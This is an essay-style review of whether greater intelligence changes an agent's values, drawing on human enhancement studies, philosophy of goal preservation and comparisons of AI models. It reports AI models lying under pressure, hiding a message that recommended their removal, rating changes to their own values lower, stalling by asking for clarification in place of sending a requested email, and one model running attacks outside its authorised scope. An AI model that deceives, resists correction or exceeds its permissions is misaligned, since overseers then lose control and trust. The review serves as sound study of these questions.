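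The evidence on lying is no more consistent. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, reduced deception by stimulating a region further back in the brain while participants divided money, but only under some conditions. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Inferior Frontal Cortex Make Truth and Lie Responses More Similar* describes the results of earlier attempts to alter deception with this kind of stimulation as contradictory and the effects as negligible. It isn't clear that such methods can improve people's morals, though philosophers argue over whether anyone should use them for that purpose.

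### Thinking for longer

More time can also improve people's performance without changing their ability, much as an AI model can reason for longer with the same weights. Researchers usually study this by comparing people who must decide quickly with people who must wait before deciding. They can also give participants a mental load, such as a long number to remember, which leaves less attention for the decision.

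In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued from a series of experiments that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. They used a game in which four strangers each receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally among the four, so a player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar she contributes, although the group gains. Participants who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least that long.

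Twenty-one laboratories jointly replicated one of these experiments, following a plan set in advance, and published the results in 2017. When they included everyone, the rushed group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that had to wait, which is practically no difference. When they left out people who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had, the rushed group seemed to contribute 10.37 percentage points more.

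The second figure is misleading for the same reason that correlations across people often are, because it compares groups that were alike when the researchers assigned them at random but no longer are. About two-thirds of the rushed participants missed the deadline, while few in the other group failed to wait. Leaving out those who missed the deadline mostly removes people who find the choice difficult and keeps people who share without having to think about it.

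Meta-analyses have also become less favourable to the idea that intuition promotes cooperation. In 2016, Rand pooled 67 studies and found 17.3 percent more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition over deliberation, in games where cooperating couldn't pay off later. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments in 2020 and found a much weaker average effect. They could detect no effect once they excluded six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Besides limiting deliberation, that instruction may hint at the answer the researchers want.

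Even a reliable effect in the common-pot game would be hard to interpret, since a hurried player may contribute only because she hasn't worked out that it will cost her money. A game in which one person divides a sum with a stranger is easier to understand. Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens pooled experiments of this kind in 2020 and found that, on average, encouraging intuition had no effect on giving.

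Thinking time may matter more for honesty. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that encouraging people to decide intuitively made them lie more when the lie would not hurt a specific person. They found no clear effect when it would.

None of these experiments gives participants much time to develop new values. A woman who would give £5 in a hurry but only £3 after a minute's thought probably still cares about strangers as much as before, and may just have remembered that her rent is due.

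### How long do the effects last?

The table shows how long researchers followed the effects in some of the main studies, and which measure in each study came closest to ability. Every outcome is a behaviour, but the dice results are better evidence about values than criminal convictions are, because the people who lied about their dice rolls had no reason to fear punishment.

| Study | What changed | Closest measure of ability | Outcome | Period covered |
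|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and colleagues | ADHD medication | None | Crime | Periods on and off medication |
| Zhang and colleagues | ADHD medication | None | Convictions | Up to two years of continuous treatment |
| Kappes and colleagues | One dose of methylphenidate | Sustained attention | Reported die rolls | A few hours |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Electrical stimulation | Impulsivity | Reported die rolls | During stimulation |
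| Replication by 21 laboratories | Time to decide | Understanding of the game | Money contributed | One decision |

If a drug changed someone's values by making her more intelligent, the change might take months. A single dose of modafinil wears off long before she could rethink her principles in much depth. Roberts and colleagues only had enough data to analyse short-term use, so we don't know whether healthy people who take stimulants for years keep even the small gains in performance.

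Patients with ADHD take medication for years, but their crime rates suggest that at least part of the benefit ends when they stop taking it. We would expect this if the drug improved their self-control. If it had led them to care more about other people, we might expect more of the improvement to remain, although a drug's effect on what someone cares about could also last only while she takes it.

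Researchers could learn more from patients who have taken medication for several years and want to know whether they still need it. A trial could randomly switch half of these patients to a placebo for a month, then test everyone's reasoning and self-control and ask them to divide money with a stranger. If the patients on the placebo reasoned less well than those still on the drug but were just as generous, their generosity would not depend on the drug's current effect on their reasoning. The medication could still have made them more generous years earlier. Only a trial that began before their first dose could show whether it had.

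## Why might a more intelligent agent keep its values, or revise them?

If someone had offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would surely have refused it. He didn't want people to die, and he could foresee that the pill might lead him to kill. Similar reasoning could lead almost any intelligent agent to protect its values. But people do change their values, sometimes after thinking hard about them, and a more intelligent person may think harder.

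Experiments with schooling and drugs raised intelligence too little to show whether the tendency to keep values or the tendency to revise them is stronger. Philosophers and AI researchers have instead tried to work out what a much more intelligent agent would have reason to do.

### The argument for stability

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect their goals unless someone took steps to prevent it. Bostrom later gave a similar argument, which goes roughly as follows:

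1. An agent has a final goal and must decide whether to let that goal change.
2. It predicts that if it keeps the goal, it will go on working towards it, and that otherwise it will work towards something else.
3. It compares these two futures by the goal it has now, since it doesn't yet have the new one.
4. By that standard, the future in which it keeps the goal is usually better, so it refuses the change.

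Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of a player who wants his football team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the opposing team, and his current team would be more likely to lose. So he has a reason to keep his goal, even if he doesn't especially value loyalty.

The argument applies only to final goals, and Bostrom describes cases where an agent would choose to change even those. An agent that nobody trusts to honour a deal might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify the change. Someone might also want to become more compassionate. Future parents often expect to love their child for its own sake, even if they don't especially like children now. They may accept this change because they already want to care about someone in that way, or because they want the experience of being a parent.

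An agent may also accept some risk of losing its goals if it gains enough in return. Suppose a woman cares only about how much she gives to charity, and gives £1,000 a year. A treatment would make her intelligent enough to earn and give twice as much, but with probability p it would also end her concern for other people. Her expected donations would be (1 – p) × £2,000, which is more than £1,000 whenever p is below 0.5, so she should accept even a 40 percent risk. Becoming more intelligent might then change her values, even though she judged the treatment entirely by her original ones.

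### What the argument assumes

The argument for stability assumes that the agent has settled final goals, can foresee how they would change, and can prevent the change. People often fail to meet these conditions.

Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what their values are. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that people have many partly independent ways of judging what is good, rather than a single overall goal. Different ways of judging take over in different situations. Someone who is very hungry eats without restraint, but when she is less hungry, she remembers that she wants to lose weight. If her values conflict like this, she may have no fixed standard for deciding which changes to resist.

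Slow changes in values are also hard to foresee. A medical student who wants to treat the poor may not expect that ten years among wealthy colleagues will make her care more about money, and she never faces a choice like Gandhi's.

Even an agent that foresees a change to its values may be unable to stop it. Children can't refuse to go to school, and developers can retrain an AI model whatever its current goals are. The process that raises intelligence might also damage values directly. Bostrom suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives after being made more intelligent, but he warns that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them.

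Greater intelligence should make an agent better at predicting and resisting changes to its goals. The argument that an agent will keep its values is therefore probably stronger for one that is already very intelligent than for one that is about to become very intelligent. But the less intelligent agent is the one that has to protect its values while its intelligence is rising.

### Would it be irrational to let a goal go?

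*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges the step from "keeping a goal helps to achieve it" to "a rational agent will keep its goals". They accept that keeping a goal usually helps, but argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

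In an online discussion of the paper, a critic describes Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will stop wanting the wall to be blue and never finish. On the view Southan and his co-authors defend, it is not irrational for her to leave the button alone, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly makes a choice that will prevent it.

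The critic seems to be right about Marian, but only if she judges the future by what she wants now. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the state of the world on each later day, and let V₀ be how much she values each state by her present goals. An agent that judges the future by its present goals tries to make this total as large as possible:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

This agent will protect its goals. Another agent might judge each day by the goals it will have on that day:

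V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

As another participant pointed out, the second agent would want to give itself very easy goals. If Marian were like this agent, she might choose to want the wall to stay exactly as it is.

Southan replied that he claims only that instrumental rationality does not require AI systems to keep their goals. The paper does not predict that they will abandon those goals, and he said there may be other reasons to expect them not to. Most people seem to judge the future by their present values, at least in cases like Gandhi's, but it is a further assumption that every intelligent agent would do the same.

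### Correcting mistakes about the facts

Intelligence most obviously changes someone's behaviour by correcting their beliefs. This changes only the means to a final goal, as it would if the man with the second job found a charity to pay for his daughter's treatment. But some of these changes look like changes in values. If a man eats lobster because he thinks lobsters can't feel pain, he may stop when he learns that they probably can. In a survey, he would then seem more concerned about animals than before. But if he had always disliked causing pain, his values haven't changed. He has only learned that eating lobster probably causes it.

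### Noticing conflicts between values

Final goals can change when someone realises that two of them conflict. A man might want to treat all people equally but also want his own country to come first. He might not notice that he can't fully achieve both until he thinks about foreign aid. Bostrom mentions that people sometimes want to change their final goals to remove such inconsistencies.

Reasoning can reveal the conflict without showing which goal to give up. The man could become consistent by being either more impartial or more nationalist. Greater intelligence could therefore push two people with the same conflict in opposite directions, depending on which goal each cares about more. Those changes could cancel out, so a study of average values might find no change.

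He could also keep both goals and compromise between them. Heylighen regards conflicting values as useful because they stop people from pursuing any one aim to extremes. Bostrom makes a related point about beliefs. A bookmaker can make money from someone whose probability estimates are inconsistent, but a person who never bets may lose very little by leaving them that way. So greater intelligence won't necessarily make someone's values more consistent, though it will probably help them notice the conflicts.

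### Asking whether a goal is worth having

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human existence relies on two different notions of intelligence. As Dung describes their objection, humans can reconsider their goals in light of what is reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligent machine should be able to do so too. If it could only find means to a fixed end, it would lack an ability that humans have.

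Dung accepts that a superintelligence might have this ability, but denies that the ability would usually give it a reason to change its goals. An accountant who launders money for a gang could write an excellent essay on why extortion is wrong, but if he cares only about getting rich, the essay gives him no reason to resign.

The essay might lead the accountant to give up some of his final goals if he also wanted to live in a way he could justify to others. Many people do seem to want this, which is perhaps why moral arguments sometimes change their lives. Reflection can therefore change an agent's final goals, but usually with the help of another goal the agent already has. An AI system might not have such a goal.

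### When the world turns out to be different

A more intelligent agent may understand the world so differently that its old goals no longer make sense. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, uses this possibility to argue against the idea that a machine could become vastly more intelligent and still want only paperclips. The essay points out that an agent has to describe its goal in terms of its picture of the world. If that picture changes, the agent must work out what counts as a paperclip in the new one, and its goal may change in the process.

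In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that people very easily keep their goals through such changes. Physics students learn from quantum mechanics that the world is nothing like they had imagined, yet they don't usually change their taste in art or lose interest in sex. Another replied that it depends on what someone learns, since losing faith in an all-powerful, perfectly good God can change a person's goals a great deal.

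The difference may be that the student's goals never depended on what matter is made of. She can still find her friends and her favourite paintings, whatever she learns about physics. But if a believer's final goal is to please God, and she concludes that there is no God, her goal no longer refers to anything she thinks exists.

Even the believer's final goals may not have changed. She may have obeyed God because she thought his commands were the best guide to helping other people. In that case, obedience was a means, and she will now look for another guide. We could test this by asking her, while she still believes, whether she would obey a command she was certain would help nobody. If she would, obedience was probably a final goal, or a means to something else such as getting into heaven.

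A physics course makes nobody vastly more intelligent, so the student is a poor guide to a superintelligence. But defending the essay on this basis weakens its original argument. If the student's new picture of the world leaves her goals unchanged, and only an enormous gain in intelligence would change them, then something other than the new picture may be responsible for the change.

If the object of a goal turns out to be different from what the agent supposed, Bostrom notes that the agent might keep the goal by translating it into its new picture of the world. A man who wants to protect a river can go on protecting it after he learns that it consists of molecules. Translation is harder if several things in the new picture could count as the old object. For example, a woman who wants to preserve her soul might decide that this means her memories, her character or her body. With greater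 intelligence, she would see the options, but her original goal might not help her choose between them.

### Would smarter people need to become kinder?

The debate over human enhancement is a good test of these arguments because it concerns raising the intelligence of people who already have values. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous without moral enhancement, because drugs, implants or genetic changes that made people more intelligent would speed up science and make terrible weapons easier to build. Even a few malicious people could then do enormous harm.

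Persson and Savulescu's argument works if some malicious people keep their values as they become more capable, even if intelligence makes no one worse. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, and that one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the two are unrelated, a country of 50 million contains 50 people with the desire, and on average 0.005 people with both the desire and the skill. If enhancement raised the share of people with the skill to one in 100, that average would rise to 0.5. To cancel the extra danger, enhancement would also have to remove the desire in 99 percent of those who had it.

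The philosopher John Harris replied in 2011 that general cognitive enhancement is one of the few promising ways to make people more moral, along with traditional methods such as education and a good upbringing. He doubted that drugs or genetic changes could target morality directly. In his view, prejudices such as racism depend partly on false beliefs, which better reasoning can correct.

Harris's argument mainly concerns factual mistakes. If a man is hostile to refugees because he thinks most of them are criminals, he may become friendlier after looking at the crime figures. But if he disliked refugees first and looked for a justification later, more intelligence might only help him find a better one. Researchers could tell these cases apart by correcting the belief and checking whether the hostility fades.

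The two sides also seem to differ over what counts as moral improvement. Someone who understands better how her actions affect others has become more competent at morality, so in one sense Harris is right almost by definition. But Persson and Savulescu are worried about motivation, and they later argued that moral goodness also requires a desire to do right strong enough to overcome selfishness and prejudice. Without that desire, a poisoner who understands exactly how much his victims will suffer may just use that knowledge to choose his poison.

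Harris is probably right about many well-meaning people, who would often treat others better if they reasoned better. But a few exceptions are enough to make Persson and Savulescu's scenario dangerous, and Harris's argument doesn't rule them out.

### Does this make education useless?

A practical version of the orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that people who hold this view must accept the awkward consequence that they can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better.

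Aaronson also points out that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Dung, who describes this example, names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This is another correlation across people, and it has an obvious confounder. Many of the scientists who fled Germany and Austria were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported him enthusiastically.

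A common reply to Aaronson is that knowledge improves people's conduct only if they already care about the right things. A girl who doesn't realise that taking a friend's toy will upset him may stop once she understands. Another girl, who doesn't care whether he is upset, may instead learn to take it when nobody is watching. Since most children care at least a little about their friends, education could improve most pupils' behaviour without changing anyone's final goals.

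So education can be useful even if gaining knowledge never changes what people ultimately want. But the word "only" in this reply is probably too strong. Preschool seems to have made children near Chicago more egalitarian, and teachers and classmates may influence what a child cares about for its own sake. Education could then improve people's values, though not by making them more intelligent.

### Would greater intelligence reveal moral truths?

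Moral realists believe that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* uses this view to argue that superintelligent agents would probably be moral. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, so if there are moral facts, these agents should have more true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a strong reason not to do it, so their final goals should come to fit their moral beliefs.

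Intelligence may not lead to true moral beliefs as reliably as it leads to true beliefs about physics. A physicist can test a theory with an experiment, but there is no agreed experiment for deciding whether a nation should put its own interests before those of foreigners. Some realists compare morality to mathematics, which very intelligent agents can learn by thinking. But a false mathematical claim eventually leads to a contradiction, while mistaken moral views might be consistent.

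If intelligence revealed moral truths, people with opposite values should come to agree as they became more intelligent. Nobody has tested this, because nobody has been able to raise people's intelligence by enough. Professional philosophers still disagree about many basic moral questions, although they are well educated and have spent years thinking about them. Perhaps they would need to be far more intelligent to agree, or perhaps their disagreement has some other cause.

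The step from belief to motivation is also doubtful. David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and be indifferent to all of them. Moral internalists hold the opposing view, that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong must have some motivation to avoid it.

Internalism would not guarantee good behaviour. The essay's writer accepts that other motives could outweigh the motivation from a moral belief. Bostrom adds that a machine with a strong enough desire for something else could pursue it anyway. He also suggests that understanding moral facts well enough to be moved by them might require a faculty other than skill at planning and prediction.

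The patients with frontotemporal dementia who kept committing crimes they knew were inappropriate give some support to Hume's view. But they may have lost self-control, so their cases don't prove that someone can make a moral judgment without any motivation to act on it.

Even if the realist argument succeeded, an agent that discovered the moral truth and acted on it could do things we would find appalling. People in the past defended slavery with great confidence, and some of our own moral beliefs may be just as mistaken.

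### Did intelligence and values evolve together?

Heylighen objects to the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. He argues that animals' knowledge and values evolved together because both helped them survive. Bats use echolocation to pick out insects to catch and obstacles to avoid. Pain and bitter tastes both predict danger and make an animal want to avoid it. On this view, an animal's values determine what it notices and learns, so its intelligence is inseparable from them.

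Heylighen adds that an agent without such values couldn't think effectively, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. In a simplified game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could check them all. An agent therefore needs some sense of what is relevant before it starts to plan, and he thinks values provide it.

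Heylighen is probably right that intelligence needs some way to ignore irrelevant possibilities, but it doesn't follow that this has to come from kind or sensible values. A chess program can ignore most moves because it has learned which ones tend to win, and a thief can ignore everything in a house except the jewellery and the exits. The values that evolved alongside human intelligence also include a desire for dominance, which Heylighen himself blames for wars and coups.

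Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human knowledge and human values from the same texts. He says a model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because that would not be a plausible continuation of human writing. That may be true of an ordinary request. But people have written a great deal about fraud, torture and murder, so a model that learns from their texts also learns how characters with terrible values think. Whether it acts like one of those characters may depend on what its developers train it to do and what a user asks for.

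His argument is also about how intelligence and values developed over millions of years. Natural selection can link two traits in a species even if neither trait affects the other in any individual. For example, if intelligent apes that cared about their relatives left more descendants, intelligence and caring about relatives could both become more common. A drug that made one ape more intelligent might still not change how much it cared about its sister.

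The same problem affects the main argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay accepts that intelligence need not lead to human morality, but predicts that agents that value intelligence for its own sake will outcompete those with narrow goals like making paperclips. Suppose 50 machines of each kind compete for computers and electricity, and only those that value intelligence survive. The survivors' average values will differ greatly from those of the original hundred, even though no machine has changed its goals.

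The more intelligent machines would not necessarily win. One reader pointed out that ants have been extremely successful without much intelligence, and that large numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's writer says it would count against the theory if models kept the goals they were trained on as they became more capable, even as their understanding of the world changed. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it became more capable, because a survey of the surviving machines would not show whether they had changed their goals or had always had the same ones.

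## What do comparisons across AI models show?

Researchers have three ways to study how an AI model's values relate to its capability. They can test many models and see whether the more capable ones have different values. They can test checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Or they can give one finished model more computation, usually by letting it reason longer before it answers.

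Comparing different models is like giving a thousand adults an IQ test and a questionnaire about their values. It can reveal a correlation between capability and values, but no model becomes more capable during the comparison. To see how greater capability changes a particular model, researchers have to follow it through training or let it reason for longer. Some of the best-known claims about AI values depend on comparisons across models, which are easy to make because anyone with access to a few dozen models can ask them all the same questions.

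### When is it still the same model?

A model that reasons for longer keeps the same weights, so it is plainly the same system. Training changes the weights, so we need another reason to call the result the same model. The simplest reason is continuity, since training changes the weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. A late checkpoint therefore grew out of the earlier ones, much as an adult grew out of a child, even if nearly every weight has changed.

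By this standard, a model that gets further training is still the same system, but a successor trained from scratch is a new one, even if it has almost the same name. A small model that learns to imitate a larger model's answers, a process called distillation, is usually a new system too.

Identity could instead depend on values. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) mentions the idea that someone whose values change radically, as a friend's might after joining a cult, may naturally be described as having become, in some sense, a different person. If we applied this idea to AI systems, no system's values could change radically, because a different system would by definition have taken its place. Defining identity by continuity of weights leaves open whether a system's values can change radically.

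Developers can also copy a checkpoint and train the two copies differently. Both then have an equal claim to be the original model, which would be a deep puzzle if they were people. Copying helps researchers because they can give the training to only one copy and compare the two.

A language model can write in the voice of a nurse, a con artist or a polite assistant without any change to its weights, and some researchers think it is more like a vast collection of characters than one stable agent. Post-training usually makes the assistant the default character. Most tests of a model's values therefore measure how the assistant answers, and a developer could change those answers a great deal without making the model more capable.

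### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between possible states of the world. They used 500 short descriptions, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they gave the model two descriptions and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first. This let them estimate how likely the model was to pick one outcome over the other.

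Next, they tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and that the model picks the option with the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then:

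P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) – μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that a fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84 percent of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose utilities seemed close.

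The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models, including choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. A model has a cycle if it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. If a model answered at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, less than 1 percent did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger.

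Ajayi and colleagues doubt that this test is demanding enough. A set of preferences over fixed statements may fit together well and still fail to carry over to new ones. They took 100 statements of the same kind and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A recession, for example, might get milder from one version to the next. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If p₁ is how often the model chooses the worst version over one of those statements, and p₇ how often it chooses the best, coherent preferences should give:

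p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Across 16 configurations of ten models, only 59.5 percent of these sequences passed on average. But when the models had to choose between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time.

Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Among three related OpenAI models with reasoning turned off, the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, passed 25.3 percent of the time, the middle one 54.1 percent, and the largest 41.3 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning turned on.

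The pass rate is an odd measure of coherence, though. A sequence fails if it dips even slightly at one step, but it passes if the model makes the same choice every time, however good or bad the version is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent with reasoning on, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend across the seven versions in only 58.0 percent of cases, so at least 22 percent of its sequences passed without one. Those choices may still be coherent, since a model can consistently prefer a cure for cancer to both a mild recession and a severe one. But a model with extreme preferences can pass more easily than one with moderate preferences, even if it is no more coherent.

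Comparing three sizes of one model also provides little evidence about scale in general. Ajayi and colleagues point out that distillation makes the causal role of scale hard to study, because a small model's coherence may come from the larger model it learned from. They suggest that distillation might even make the smaller model more coherent than its teacher.

Both findings could be correct. Larger models may have fewer contradictory preferences about a fixed list of outcomes, yet still fail to apply the same preferences when the details change. Mazeika and colleagues tested more models across a wider range of sizes, so their evidence for a correlation between scale and the absence of cycles seems fairly strong. It is weaker evidence that larger models have stable values in any broader sense.

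### Coherent about what?

A model can become more consistent whatever its values are. If we reversed every preference of a model that had no preference cycles, so that it chose the asteroid over the kayak and more poverty over less, it would still have no cycles. The fact that larger models have fewer cycles is therefore not evidence either way about whether they care about better things.

Mazeika and colleagues separately examined what the models preferred. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be. The researchers suspect this is because developers train their models on much the same text. More capable models also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force, but their ratings of other kinds of power showed no trend.

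One alarming result was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. OpenAI probably did not want it to have this preference.

The researchers also had models rate futures in which their own preferences had flipped. Larger models tended to rate bigger reversals lower, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument that agents protect their goals. But giving a change in values a low rating is different from acting to prevent it, and the researchers say their results don't show that current models resist retraining.

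In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's preferences without making it larger. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its choices matched those of the assembly's majority 73.2 percent of the time before this training and 90.6 percent afterwards. If a little extra training can change preferences this much, differences in training could easily produce a correlation between model size and values.

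### Are larger models more honest?

Many tests of honesty give models credit for knowing facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They first gave a model a prompt that pressured it to say something false, perhaps in a press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way and treated the answer it gave consistently as its belief. If its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted a lie. If it gave the same wrong answer with and without pressure, they counted it as inaccurate but honest.

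Across 27 models from five families, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and –0.60 with honesty, so the models trained with more computation tended to lie more.

The correlation doesn't show that making a model more capable makes it less honest, because part of it could come from the scoring. A model can't contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold, so Ren and colleagues did not count cases without a consistent belief as lies. Suppose a small model and a large model both lie in half the cases where they have a belief. If the small model has a belief in 60 percent of cases and the large one in 90 percent, their honesty scores will be 70 and 55 percent, and the large model will look less honest only because it has beliefs in more cases.

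Obedience could also play a part, since some of the prompts ask for disinformation and a model that follows instructions more reliably will produce more of it. Ren and colleagues think that the higher honesty scores probably reflect developers' design choices and fine-tuning, not just the capabilities that models gain in pre-training. Their results differed widely between developers, with xAI's Grok 2 lying in 63.0 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent.

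### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, put 23 models into 11 simulated situations where they could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant sorted messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommended getting rid of the AI. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly varied 12 features of the situations. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent calculating how to achieve a goal. One of these was whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for. The other six, such as the date, should matter much less to such an agent.

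Because the researchers varied these features at random, their results are good evidence about what makes a particular model misbehave in such situations. But their comparison of four groups of models, sorted by capability, was again a comparison of different systems. Strategic features did not become clearly more or less important as capability rose.

There was some evidence that more capable models react more strongly to a conflict of goals. The effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, particularly in one situation where a user asked them to send an urgent email. When their goals conflicted with the user's, these models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. That counted as misbehaviour, but it might just be caution.

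In a more recent comparison by the institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The difference may partly reflect skill rather than willingness, because Astra is much better at breaking into computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

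The two models differ in more than capability. OpenAI describes changes in how it tried to align Astra, from the text used in pre-training to the grading in later training. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, the opposite of the institute's result. The ranking seems to depend on the situation, and neither set of tests can show how greater capability would have changed Sol.

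### When larger models get more value training

Suppose a developer releases three models, each ten times the size of the one before. The developer expects more people to use the larger models, so it gives them more honesty training. The table shows how often each model answers honestly, and two predictions of how often it would if all three had received the same 10,000 training examples.

| Model | Honesty examples | Honest answers | With 10,000 examples, if size has no effect | With 10,000 examples, if size reduces honesty |
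|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 20,000 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Large | 30,000 | 80% | 60% | 50% |

If size has no effect, every extra 10,000 examples must add 10 percentage points. But the results fit equally well if they add 15 points and each tenfold increase in size takes away 5. In either case, an outsider who tested the three models would find a perfect correlation between size and honesty.

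Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of size from that of honesty training, because the two are perfectly correlated. The outsider probably couldn't adjust for the training unless the developer published how much each model received. The bias could also run the other way, for example if a developer trained its largest model mainly to write code and spent little time training it to behave well. Developers can also hold back models that behave badly in tests. If they are stricter about their most capable models, the capable models that outsiders can study will be unusually well behaved.

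A developer could solve much of the problem by training models of several sizes on the same text and giving them all the same post-training. Training several models of each size from different random starting weights would show how much of the difference between sizes was due to chance. This would be a real experiment on the average effect of size, but it would not follow any one model as it became more capable.

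### Why twenty models are not twenty observations

Models from one developer tend to share training data, post-training methods and ideas about how an assistant should behave. If twenty models come from four developers, a choice made at one company can affect five of them at once. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent models the twenty are worth when we want to relate capability to values:

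effective number = n / (1 + (m – 1) × r_C × r_V)

Here n is the number of models and m is the number from each developer. The term r_C is the correlation in capability between two models from the same developer, and r_V is the same for values, after allowing for any effect of capability. If r_C is 0.5 and r_V is 0.8, then:

20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 7.7

With 20 independent models, a correlation of about 0.44 would be statistically significant. With eight, it would have to be about 0.71.

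If every developer had models across the whole range of capability, r_C would be close to zero and little information would be lost. But in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, all three Meta models were in the least capable group and all three Google models were in the next one. The top two groups contained only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so any difference in style between Meta's and Anthropic's models could look like an effect of capability.

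This seems to have happened with one of the 12 features. Adding a lot of irrelevant material to a situation seemed to affect misbehaviour differently depending on a model's capability. But Anthropic's models misbehaved more with the extra material, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the effect varied between developers rather than with capability.

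Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. Ten large models from ten companies may agree mainly because they were trained on much the same text, which is how Mazeika and colleagues explain the similar preferences of large models. Counting configurations of one model as separate models is riskier still. Six of the 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested were versions of GPT-5.4 (three sizes, each with reasoning on and off), so a quirk in how OpenAI trained that family could have affected more than a third of their results.

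## Do an AI model's choices change when it reasons more with the same weights?

A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which usually helps it with mathematics and logic. Many developers now train models to do this at length and let users choose how much. The weights stay the same however long the model reasons, so longer reasoning is the closest machine counterpart to giving one person more time to think.

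Researchers can isolate the effect of more reasoning more easily in a model than in a person, who may remember her earlier choice when she faces it again. A model normally starts each conversation from the same weights with no memory of the last one, so researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times with little reasoning and a hundred times with a lot. Apart from chance, any difference in its answers is the effect of the extra reasoning on that particular model.

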